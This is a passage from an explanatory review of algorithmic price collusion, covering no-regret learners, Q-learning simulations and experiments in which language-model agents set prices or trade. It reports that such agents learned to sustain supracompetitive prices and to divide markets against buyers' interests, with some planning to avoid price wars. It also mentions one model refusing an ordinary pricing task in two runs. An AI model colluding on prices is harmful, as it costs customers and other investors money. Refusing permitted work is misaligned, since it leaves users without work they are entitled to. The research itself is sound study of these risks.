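- Swap regret allows for more selective changes, such as replacing every $10 price with $9 and leaving all other prices alone. It compares the seller's profit with that of the best set of such replacements.

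A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The two kinds of regret lead to very different conclusions about competition.

Suppose two sellers with no costs offer identical goods to a customer who will pay up to $1. They always charge the same price, which varies from round to round between 37 cents and $1. The chance that it is at least x dollars is 0.37/x, so it is at least 50 cents in 74% of rounds and exactly $1 in 37%. The average price is 74 cents, so each seller earns 37 cents per round.

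Neither seller could have earned more by charging the same price in every round, so neither has any external regret. A price just under 50 cents would have won the customer in 74% of rounds, for an average of 37 cents per round. A price just under $1 would have won in 37% of rounds, also for an average of 37 cents. But each seller has large swap regret, because whenever it charged $1, its rival did too, and they split the sale. If it had charged 99 cents in those rounds alone, it would have earned 99 cents each time instead of 50.

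*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both observations for markets in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Two learners without external regret can sustain high prices. In their calculations for several standard demand curves, each earns at most about 37% of a monopolist's profit, compared with 50% in an equal cartel. Two learners without swap regret end up with at most the margin from a price one step, such as a cent, above cost.

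With two sellers, high prices are again possible if one learner has no swap regret and the other has only no external regret. With three or more sellers, two learners with no swap regret are enough to bring prices down. Even if all the learners have only no external regret, the highest possible profits fall exponentially as the number of sellers grows, and are negligible with more than five.

Any two learners without swap regret are certain to reach the low prices. The high-price results are more like the folk theorem, because they show only what some pair of learners could do. Maiti and colleagues note that a learner without external regret won't necessarily behave this way.

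### Committing to a pricing rule

In the matching-prices example, something has to keep the two sellers coordinated. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can also be high without such coordination. One seller deploys a no-regret learner and leaves it running. The other then sets its own prices, knowing that it faces a learner.

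If the second seller draws its prices at random from the same range and with the same probabilities as before, ignoring the learner, the learner would earn about 37 cents at any price in the range. If the second seller makes high prices very slightly more common, the learner's best price is just under $1, and it will learn to charge that. The learner then makes the sale in the 37% of rounds when its rival charges $1. The second seller makes the sale in the other rounds, at lower prices, and also averages about 37 cents. The customer therefore pays 74 cents on average, although the product costs nothing to supply.

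Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if one seller uses any no-regret learning algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices end up well above cost. If the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the second can also draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution such that neither seller would gain by switching algorithms. An algorithm with no swap regret therefore doesn't protect customers if only one of the two sellers uses it.

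This challenges a view common among economists, including Calvano and colleagues, that prices stay high either because sellers threaten to punish or because someone has failed to maximise profit. Here both sellers do well, and neither algorithm contains an explicit threat. But suppose the second seller always charged 98 cents to try to take the whole market. The learner would soon find that charging 97 cents is more profitable, and the second seller would lose its customers. Tran and Yu's definition counts this response as enforcement, even though the learner was only seeking profit.

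### Which learners compete

Sellers that use common no-regret methods often compete with each other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, in a market where the cheaper of two sellers takes every customer, prices fall to the competitive level when both use "mean-based" methods, which favour the prices that would have earned most on average so far.

Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning algorithms against one another and against copies of themselves in a market of this type. One of them, upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached the competitive region, compared with five of the seven that included it. When two copies of UCB competed, the price stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the price ceiling (1).

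Hansen, Misra and Pai had earlier described how identical algorithms with no random element can get stuck in this way. The algorithms test the same prices at the same time, so neither collects data on what it would gain by undercutting the other. Two copies of UCB may get stuck for the same reason. If so, the high price results from a failure to learn, and a seller that tried a lower price on its own would earn more.

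## Simulations of self-taught pricing and trading algorithms

Q-learning bots also tend to settle on prices above the competitive level. Economists disagree about whether the bots have learned to punish price cuts or have failed to learn, as two copies of UCB may have done. If they have failed to learn, a firm with a better program could take customers from the firms that use them.

### One update, worked through

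After each round, a Q-learning bot updates its estimate for the action it just took. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and a second number, which is the round's profit plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation.

In the market with two prices, each seller earns $337 if both charge the high price and $223 if both charge the low one. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns $368 and its rival earns $118. Calvano and colleagues set the starting estimate for each price to the value of charging that price forever against a rival that picks at random. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar in every round is worth $20 today, so the low price starts at 20 × (368 + 223)/2 = $5,910 and the high price at 20 × (337 + 118)/2 = $4,550.

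Suppose both sellers charged the high price in the last round. The bot now tries the high price again as an experiment, and its rival happens to do the same. The bot earns $337 and faces the same situation again, where the best estimate is still $5,910. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new estimate for the high price is

0.85 × 4,550 + 0.15 × (337 + 0.95 × 5,910) ≈ 4,760

The estimate has risen by $210, but the bot will still charge the low price whenever it isn't experimenting. Yet two sellers that always charge the high price each earn a stream worth $6,740, against $4,460 if both always charge the low one. A bot can't discover this while its rival picks at random, because the low price then earns $68 more per round on average. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* explains more generally that a rival picking at random never punishes anyone, so the best reply to it can't be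 collusive. Bots can learn to collude only once they mostly stop experimenting, which is one reason training takes so long.

### What happens after a forced price cut

Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but the modern debate began in 2020, when Calvano and colleagues examined the strategies that led to such prices. Each of their experiments consisted of 1,000 sessions, in which two bots played until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. The bots chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the rate at which experimentation declined.

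Nearly every session converged. The average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations and was 0.85 in the one that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. Only 28% of the sessions with that combination ended with both bots charging the same constant price. In the others, the bots charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle. In about half of the sessions, each bot's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average a bot earned only 0.2% less than it could have.

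The bots also competed in settings where theory rules out collusion. Bots with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and they ended up close to the competitive level. With a discount factor of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and much of that 0.16 could come from the coarse grid of 15 prices.

To test whether the bots punished undercutting, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs and forced one bot to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both had been charging $1.78, the other bot responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to $1.54, however large the original cut. The first bot, by then following its own strategy again, charged just above $1.54 on average, which suggests that its estimates already accounted for its rival's response. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases, and they put the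 typical loss at 3–4% of discounted profits.

None of the bots learned a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to a price cut by keeping prices low forever. While bots are still experimenting, one will soon cut its price by accident, and a grim trigger would then keep both bots' prices low. Strategies that return to high prices after a cut persist despite such accidents.

The profit index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Random entry and exit by one seller weakened collusion more than any other change tested. The index dropped below 0.60, punishments became mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts became profitable.

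### Training time, exploration and other algorithms

If sellers changed prices once an hour, a million rounds of learning would take 114 years. The bots also discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 rounds account for over 99% of the value of a steady profit, so high prices that arrive hundreds of thousands of rounds later are worth practically nothing at the start. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel made timing one of their main objections in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), and in the version published in 2026 they conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective.

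Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and offered two partial answers. Profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and firms could train their bots in advance. To test how much training carries over, they paired trained bots with new partners and switched off random experiments. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. So the bots had learned to coordinate mostly with one specific partner, but their training gave them a head start with another. However, den Boer and colleagues report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that collusion broke down when bots moved from the training environment to a different market.

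A second dispute concerns exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration, not to sophisticated algorithms. The paper proves that high prices can lock in once the algorithms stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) studied bots that have no memory and so cannot punish rivals. With enough exploration, these bots should eventually reach the competitive outcome, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors. Someone who stopped the simulation early could mistake slow learning for collusion.

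*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise cites simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all. This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found the highest profits where exploration was extensive. Whether exploration ever stops may matter more than how much of it there is. The bots in Calvano and colleagues' simulations eventually stopped experimenting, whereas bots that continued to pick random prices would keep disrupting any collusion.

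In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), each firm chooses how much its bot explores, picking the rate that is best for itself. Firms then explore more than would be best for them jointly, which weakens collusion but never removes it. This addresses the concern that high prices appear only at settings a researcher happened to pick, at least when all firms use Q-learning.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the learning rule. In their faster version, a bot works out what every price would have earned in the last round and updates all of those estimates at once. Den Boer and colleagues report that prices then became competitive, and conclude that "just a little more intelligence" can remove the effect. But Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, point out that this method assumes precise knowledge of how actions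 lead to payoffs, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't need.

Asker and colleagues also studied bots that update one estimate at a time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defended the original finding in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replying that those bots explored mechanically and that bots which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. But they also conceded that a programming detail can decide the outcome.

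Den Boer and colleagues also challenged the forced price cut as a test, showing that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same fall and recovery. A trained pair returns to its usual prices from almost any starting point, so almost any disturbance will end in a recovery. The fall is also partly to be expected, because the price of $1.78 is the tenth of the 15 available and a bot that responded at random would charge about $1.70 on average. The actual response of $1.54 is well below that, which suggests punishment rather than a random response. It doesn't settle whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Tran and Yu later re-tested Q-learners to address that question.

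The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that, for collusion to arise, competitors must all use the same Q-learning algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though Q-learning does worse than the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit agreement. This is a strong argument that rivals who build their own Q-learning bots are unlikely to collude by accident, but it is weaker if they buy the same software from one supplier.

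### Traders that watch the price

Dou and colleagues extended the debate to financial markets, where a bot sees less of what its rivals do. They adapted Kyle's model of informed traders, noise traders and a market maker. In each round, two informed Q-learning bots trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. The researchers also added a group of contrarian investors, who ignore news about the asset's value. The group buys ξ more units for every dollar that the price falls below the asset's expected value.

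The market maker dislikes both holding a large inventory and setting a price far from the true value. If θ is the weight on pricing errors, and prices and values are again relative to the expected value, the best price is

p = (ξy + θE[v | y]) / (ξ² + θ)

where y is the total order flow and E[v | y] is the best estimate of the value given that flow. With no contrarian investors, ξ is zero and the price equals the best estimate, as in Kyle's original model. With many of them, the price is close to y/ξ, at which they absorb the whole order flow.

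Each bot chooses among 15 order sizes, knowing the asset's current value and the last round's value and price. It keeps an estimate for each combination of order size and information, 46,500 in all. The bots needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. In the main simulations ξ is 500, so each unit moves the price by a fifth of a cent. If the asset is worth $1 more than expected, each trader buys 167 units at the competitive level and 125 at the cartel level. A trader deviating from the cartel level profits most by buying about 62 more units.

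How visible such a deviation is depends on the noise traders. Dou and colleagues compared a quiet market, where the standard deviation of their total order is 0.1 units, with a noisy one, where it is 100. The bots earned similar profits in both, but in different ways:

| | Quiet market | Noisy market |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the deviation, in standard deviations of noise | 625 | 0.6 |
| Next round after a forced deviation | both bots trade aggressively | both trade as before |
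| Effect of more noise on the bots' profits | lower | higher |
| Effect of a higher discount factor on profits | higher | almost none |
| Average profit of each bot per round | about 54 | about 54 |
| Average losses of others per round | contrarian investors 108 | contrarian investors 88, noise traders 20 |

In the quiet market, the profit index was about 0.75, or profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. The bots had learned something close to Green and Porter's price trigger. They did not react when the researchers disturbed the price by a tiny amount, but larger disturbances all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, which was much weaker a round later. When the researchers hid the last price from the bots, the profit index fell to zero. This is better evidence of enforcement than a forced deviation alone, because it shows that the extra profits depended on the bots monitoring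 the price.

The bots reach this behaviour without working out what their rivals are doing. While everyone trades at random, large orders earn the most, so the bots start out aggressive. Once they mostly stop experimenting, they face each other's large orders and lower their estimates of what such orders earn. After rounds in which the price has moved only moderately, small orders eventually become the better choice. When both bots place small orders, the price keeps moving moderately, so the pattern reinforces itself. After a large price movement, large orders remain the better choice, and placing them acts as the punishment.

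### Why price triggers fail in noisy or efficient markets

Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can't sustain collusion through price triggers when noise trading is heavy. Cheating then hardly changes the chance that the price crosses any trigger. A strict trigger sets off punishments all the time, whether or not anyone cheats, and a lenient one leaves cheating unpunished.

The proof also rules out price triggers in an efficient market, where the market maker cares mainly about matching the price to the asset's value, even if there is little noise. In Kyle's model, informed traders trade less when noise traders do, so their orders never stand out. Suppose two informed traders form a cartel, the market maker sets prices expecting this, and the asset's value is one standard deviation above expectations. A trader who deviates then profits most by increasing its order by 0.25 standard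 deviations of noise trading. This ratio is the same however little noise there is, so the price never reveals deviations well enough for price triggers to work.

The simulations test the efficient case less well than the noisy one. For the efficient case they set ξ to 5 and θ to 0.1, but at those values the pricing formula gives the best estimate of the asset's value a weight of only 0.4%, so the price was far from efficient in Kyle's sense. The bots did not learn price triggers at those values.

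### Why bad luck sticks

In the noisy market, the bots earned high profits without punishing anyone. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, a learning bias that makes a bot abandon aggressive orders too early.

Suppose an aggressive order earns either 40 or −20 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious order always earns 9. To keep the arithmetic simple, the bot ignores future rounds, has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts with the correct estimates of 10 and 9. It places the aggressive order. One bad draw changes the estimate to

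0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

The cautious order now looks better, so the bot switches to it. Because the bot updates only its estimate for the order it places, its estimate for the aggressive order stays at 7. If the bot has stopped experimenting, it never tries the aggressive order again and earns 9 per round instead of 10.

A good first draw would have raised the estimate to 13. The bot would then have kept placing the aggressive order, and later results would have pulled the estimate back towards 10. But when bad luck makes the bot drop the order, the estimate stays too low because the bot collects no more data on it. This can happen even after a good first draw, since two bad draws in a row would lower the estimate from 13 to 9.7 and then to 6.7, and the bot would drop the order.

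Random experiments can correct the mistake, but their results also depend on luck. If the estimate is 7, a trial that earns 40 would raise it to 10.3 and bring the aggressive order back into use, while a trial that loses 20 would lower it to 4.3.

The bias is strongest for large orders because a price movement caused by noise traders costs more on a large order than on a small one. The bot therefore behaves like a risk-averse trader, although nobody programmed it to. A high learning rate strengthens the bias by giving each unlucky round more weight. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues found that a high learning rate also raised the bots' joint profits.

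If only one bot gave up aggressive orders, it would earn less. But when both do, each gains more from the other's restraint than it loses through its own. When the researchers forced one bot in the noisy market to trade more aggressively for one round, it earned more in that round at the other's expense, and the other did not respond. A better trader could therefore exploit the bots in the noisy market, but not the pair in the quiet market.

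Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion, driven by "artificial intelligence" in the quiet market and by "artificial stupidity" in the noisy one. Their definition requires only that traders earn more than the competitive profit and that each could gain for a round by deviating at the others' expense. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, which would exclude over-pruning. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling either case collusion, since Dou and colleagues themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. The choice of word matters legally, but other investors lose money under both mechanisms.

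### Less liquid and less informative markets

Both mechanisms also make the market work less well. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by the ratio of the variance of informed traders' orders to the variance of noise traders' orders. In the quiet market, a full cartel would reduce each informed order by a quarter, from 167 to 125 units, and cut this ratio by 44%. At the simulated profit index of 0.75, if both bots trade with the same steady intensity, their orders are an eighth smaller than under competition and the ratio falls by about 23%.

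Liquidity is measured as high when a noise trader's order hardly changes the market maker's inventory. Liquidity and informativeness were lower, and prices were further from true values, when the bots' profits were closer to those of a cartel. Under both mechanisms, as the number of bots rose from two to nine, profits generally fell and the market measures improved.

### From simulated bots to deployed ones

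Calvano et al. and Dou et al. present their simulations as proofs of concept. They show that bots can earn supracompetitive profits without being told to cooperate, but not how often this happens in real markets. The choice of algorithm is one reason to doubt that the results apply there. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that most of these experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is particularly common in commercial pricing.

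Using identical competitors is another simplification. In the earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues gave all traders the same algorithm and settings, and said this similarity helped collusion but was not strictly necessary. They suggested that real firms might have similar bots because they build on the same underlying models. They also argued that no firm would want to upgrade, since rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. But this argument assumes that firms already hold back for their common benefit, which is what the simulations were meant to explain.

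Training algorithms before deployment could avoid the long learning time in live markets, but it would not make the simulations realistic. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take more than seven months, and 50 billion would take almost 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues consider live training impractical and note that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first. How such a bot behaves after deployment depends on how closely the simulated market resembles the real one and on whether its rivals behave like its training partners.

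Real sellers may cut prices without trying to take rivals' customers, for example because their costs have fallen. In the pricing simulations, costs never change unexpectedly for one seller alone, so a bot rarely has to tell these motives apart. Calvano and colleagues warn that this ambiguity in real markets could make collusion harder to sustain. They could examine every entry in their bots' tables, but firms seldom disclose the software they use.

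## Experiments with language models as competing sellers

A language model can set prices from its first day, whereas a Q-learning bot that changed its price once an hour might need a century of training. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would also set high prices. They put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is $1.473 and the cartel price is $1.925.

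Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received its instructions, its cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and data from up to 100 past rounds. A language model retains no memory between calls, so the agent also received the two short files of plans and insights from its previous reply. It then wrote down its observations, rewrote both files and set a price.

An agent with no rival found the most profitable price in all 12 test runs when it kept its files between rounds, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers wiped them after each round. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because the four other models they tried never found that price. One of these, Claude 2.1, refused the task in two of its three runs.

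### What one sentence in the prompt can do

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both instructed the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The profit-focused prompt also instructed it not to "take actions which undermine profitability", while the sales-focused prompt added that a seller who charges less than its competitor typically sells more.

Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. With the sales-focused prompt, the average price was $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and cartel levels. With the profit-focused prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the cartel level, and total profit came close to the maximum. The sales-focused prompt didn't tell the agents anything new, since agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

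Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt, and prices averaged $1.79.

GPT-4 agents also bid low in auctions that Fish and colleagues ran in 2024. Two bidders valued an item equally and the higher bidder paid its own bid, so competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments each earned an average profit of 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% for agents whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often.

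### Plans to avoid a price war

The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Sentences about avoiding a price war were more common with the profit-focused prompt. But they were a tiny share of the plans, and what a model writes may not determine the price it sets.

Fish and colleagues edited the agents' plans to test whether they affect prices. They rewound completed runs to one of the early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. The agent charged 3.9 cents more on average than it had originally. When they used sentences about undercutting instead, and again erased the insights, the price fell by 3.8 cents. Erasing the insights can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the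 plans do affect prices. The effect in a single round is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices, so there may be other causes too.

The agents also responded slightly to each other's prices. When a rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round, an agent with the profit-focused prompt charged about 1 cent less, and one with the sales-focused prompt charged about 0.2 cents less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but such a small response doesn't establish that undercutting is unprofitable.

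### Prompts that another model improves

If wording matters this much, firms could have software search for the most profitable prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents set prices for 30 rounds in each of four markets. A language model then read the records and revised the advice that both agents shared. The model could offer general strategies but no specific prices. Tian repeated this cycle three times.

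Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier. After the third revision, each agent's profit was also closer to what it would earn in a cartel. The same pattern appeared in four new markets. By then the advice included keeping a steady discount to the rival's price and avoiding identical prices. An earlier revision had recommended raising prices when the rival's prices drifted upwards.

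One model read both sellers' records and gave them the same advice, as if two competitors had hired the same consultant. Sellers that improved their prompts separately might learn to undercut each other instead.

### Unequal patience, data and software

Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. Their main agents used an openly available DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent's prompt included its discount factor, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. A run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each condition ten times with DeepSeek and some conditions five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The percentages compare the average price with the competitive price.

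| Two sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| Both impatient | $1.47 (0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 (+7%) | $2.09 (+42%) |
| 32 billion against 14 billion parameters | $1.78 (+21%) | not tested |
| Language model against a trained Q-learning bot that has stopped learning | $1.51 (+2%) | not tested |
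| Language model against a Q-learning bot that is still learning | $1.58 (+8%) | not tested |

In theory, one impatient seller is enough to end collusion, yet the DeepSeek pair with unequal patience still charged 10% more than the competitive price. Mistakes may explain part of this. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. According to the market's demand formula, the impatient agent would have earned the most by charging $1.55, but its profit would have risen by less than 1%. An agent that doesn't know the formula could easily miss such a small gain.

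DeepSeek agents charged lower prices when one had more data than the other, because the better-informed agent took advantage of its rival. In one run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The better-informed agent first tried raising its price, got no response and settled at $1.55.

The GPT-5-mini results are less reassuring for buyers. Differences between the sellers lowered the price there too, but only from $2.31 to $2.00 or $2.09, which is closer to, though still above, the price a cartel would choose. At $2.31, the sellers charged more than was in their own interest, because so many customers stayed away that each seller earned only about 7% more than under competition.

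Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly affected the price, but the agents took more than twice as long to settle on it. In one run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady early on, the smaller one gradually followed, and the larger one then undercut it by about 5 cents.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning bot kept prices low. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the bot can't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. The 1,000-round runs may also have been too short, because trained Q-learning bots need many thousands of rounds to adjust to a new partner.

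### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested larger groups of patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they measured all three against the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers are added. Recalculating with the same demand formula gives higher figures:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference | Price index |
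|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three agents charged exactly the cartel price for a market of their size. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion, but five agents still charged well above the competitive price. They never settled on a common price. The $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so most customers may have faced higher prices.

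### One model, two ways of setting prices

The same model can behave like a cartel member or a competitor depending on the software around it. Bichler and colleagues showed this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a market where two sellers offer identical goods that cost 10 cents to supply. All customers buy from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 36 cents.

A full-record agent saw both sellers' prices from each of the last 100 rounds and named one price per round. A summary agent saw only how well each of its own prices had done. It assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and the software drew prices from this distribution for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when two full-record agents competed and 95% when two summary agents competed.

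To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed the full-record agents one feature at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Prices stayed near the cartel level when the agents gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the full record with a summary. With all the changes together, the index fell to 0.13. Results varied widely between the five runs of each version, so the sizes are rough, but the information available to the agents clearly mattered more than how they stated their choice.

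Their notes changed in the same way. When the sellers had full records and could see rival prices, 96–99% of the notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war with it. When they had summaries and could not see rival prices, 3–6% did.

A firm has little reason to pay for a language model unless it earns more than cheaper software. In Bichler and colleagues' tournament, the standard learning algorithms mostly reached competitive prices eventually. But markets without an algorithm that used the rival's prices took a median of about 600,000 rounds, which gives a faster competitor plenty of time to profit. Over 2,000 rounds, summary agents earned 71–72% of the total profit against each of four standard algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. Customers kept 72–84% of the gains from trade in these markets.

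The full-record agents did worse against algorithms that used their prices. In one run, an algorithm called coin betting kept its price just below the agent's and took 71% of the profit. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

### Anchor and harvest

When Bichler and colleagues paired a full-record agent with a summary agent that chose anew every round, one agent kept the market price high and the other won customers by charging slightly less. Prices did not settle halfway between the two extremes.

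In a run where each agent saw the other's prices, the full-record agent charged the maximum of 36 cents throughout the last 100 rounds. The summary agent matched it in two-thirds of those rounds and charged one step less in the rest. It got half the customers when the prices were equal and all of them when it was cheaper, which gave it about two-thirds of the profit.

When the summary agent couldn't see its rival's price, prices moved in cycles. The full-record agent set a high price, the summary agent followed below it, and the full-record agent occasionally cut its price to win customers back before raising it again. Hiding rival prices lowered the average price here too, to 26 cents, but that was still far above the competitive range of 10 to about 13 cents. The summary agent could infer from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

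Each result comes from a single run, and the outcome depends on which agents take part. A market of four full-record agents ended at the maximum price, while three-seller markets that mixed the two types ended at or near the competitive price.

### Four companies' models in one market

Real competitors may buy their models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price for four sellers is $1.33, and the cartel price is $2.05.

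| Models used by the four sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

A low profit index can also result from prices that are too high. The four GPT agents earned less than competitive sellers because their prices drifted so high that customers left. The Gemini agents all opened at $3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs they stayed there, each earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

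Opening prices help to explain the results in mixed markets. Agents adjusted their prices quickly in the first 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude mostly stopped responding to rivals. Prices in markets with Gemini started high and tended to settle high. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT agents, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them.

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept the price up but earned less than the DeepSeek agents. Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. This gap was enough for each DeepSeek agent to earn more than a Gemini agent by over a quarter of the difference between cartel and competitive profit. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents cut their prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

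The market with one of each of the four models came closest to competition. But none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from the average of its component markets on Lee's main test, after correction for the number of comparisons. The four-model market barely reached significance on a second test. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones.

### Whether differences protect buyers

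Keppo and colleagues conclude that several kinds of difference between agents make collusion fragile, whereas Lee finds that mixing models does not reduce it in general. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline each study uses. Keppo and colleagues start with two patient agents, the most collusive DeepSeek pair they tested, and find that replacing one with an impatient agent lowers the price from $1.80 to $1.62. If the starting pair is instead two impatient agents, replacing one with a patient agent raises the price from $1.47 to $1.62. Whether the mixed market helps or harms buyers therefore depends on which pair it is compared with.

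Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the uniform markets for the same models, which can also hide a benefit to buyers. The profit index in the Gemini–DeepSeek market is about as high as in the all-Gemini market, but the average price is 47 cents lower. Buyers would therefore pay less if two sellers in an all-Gemini market switched to DeepSeek, but 31 cents more if two sellers in an all-DeepSeek market switched to Gemini.

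The studies also differ in what they varied among the sellers. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices most reliably by giving one seller a different goal, less information or another type of algorithm. Lee's agents all had the same goal and information, as did Keppo and colleagues' larger and smaller models, and the remaining differences between agents did much less to stop collusion. When Fish and colleagues gave each of two sellers a different prompt, both prices stayed above the competitive level. The agent with the profit-focused prompt charged more and earned less than its rival, much like Lee's Gemini agents.

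The experiments don't show that variety among sellers generally protects buyers. A seller that behaves differently helps buyers if it keeps undercutting the others until they give up their high prices. If it stops just below those prices, as in the anchor-and-harvest runs, buyers pay nearly as much as before and the profit goes to a different seller.

### Dividing products instead of raising prices

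Sellers can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Economists often study this in a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms can each make products A and B. The price of each product is $12 minus $1 for every unit of that product sold. One firm makes A for $2 a unit and B for $4, while the other makes A for $4 and B for $2.

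If both firms compete in both products, the cheaper producer of each sells 4 units and the other sells 2, at a price of $6, and each firm earns $20. If each firm drops the product that costs it more to make, the remaining seller of each product sells 5 units at $7, and each firm earns $25. Either firm could then make an extra $2.25 in one round by returning to the product it dropped.

Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents play a game of this type. According to Lee, the agents divided the products in this way without communicating. Specialisation is not suspicious in itself, because each product is cheaper to make at one of the firms, but it harms buyers when a firm leaves a market where it could still make money.

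*Institutional AI* (2026) started from this experiment. According to Lee's summary, the study covered three models from different companies, and pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. This agrees with Lee's overall result for prices, although the game and the number of sellers differed.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

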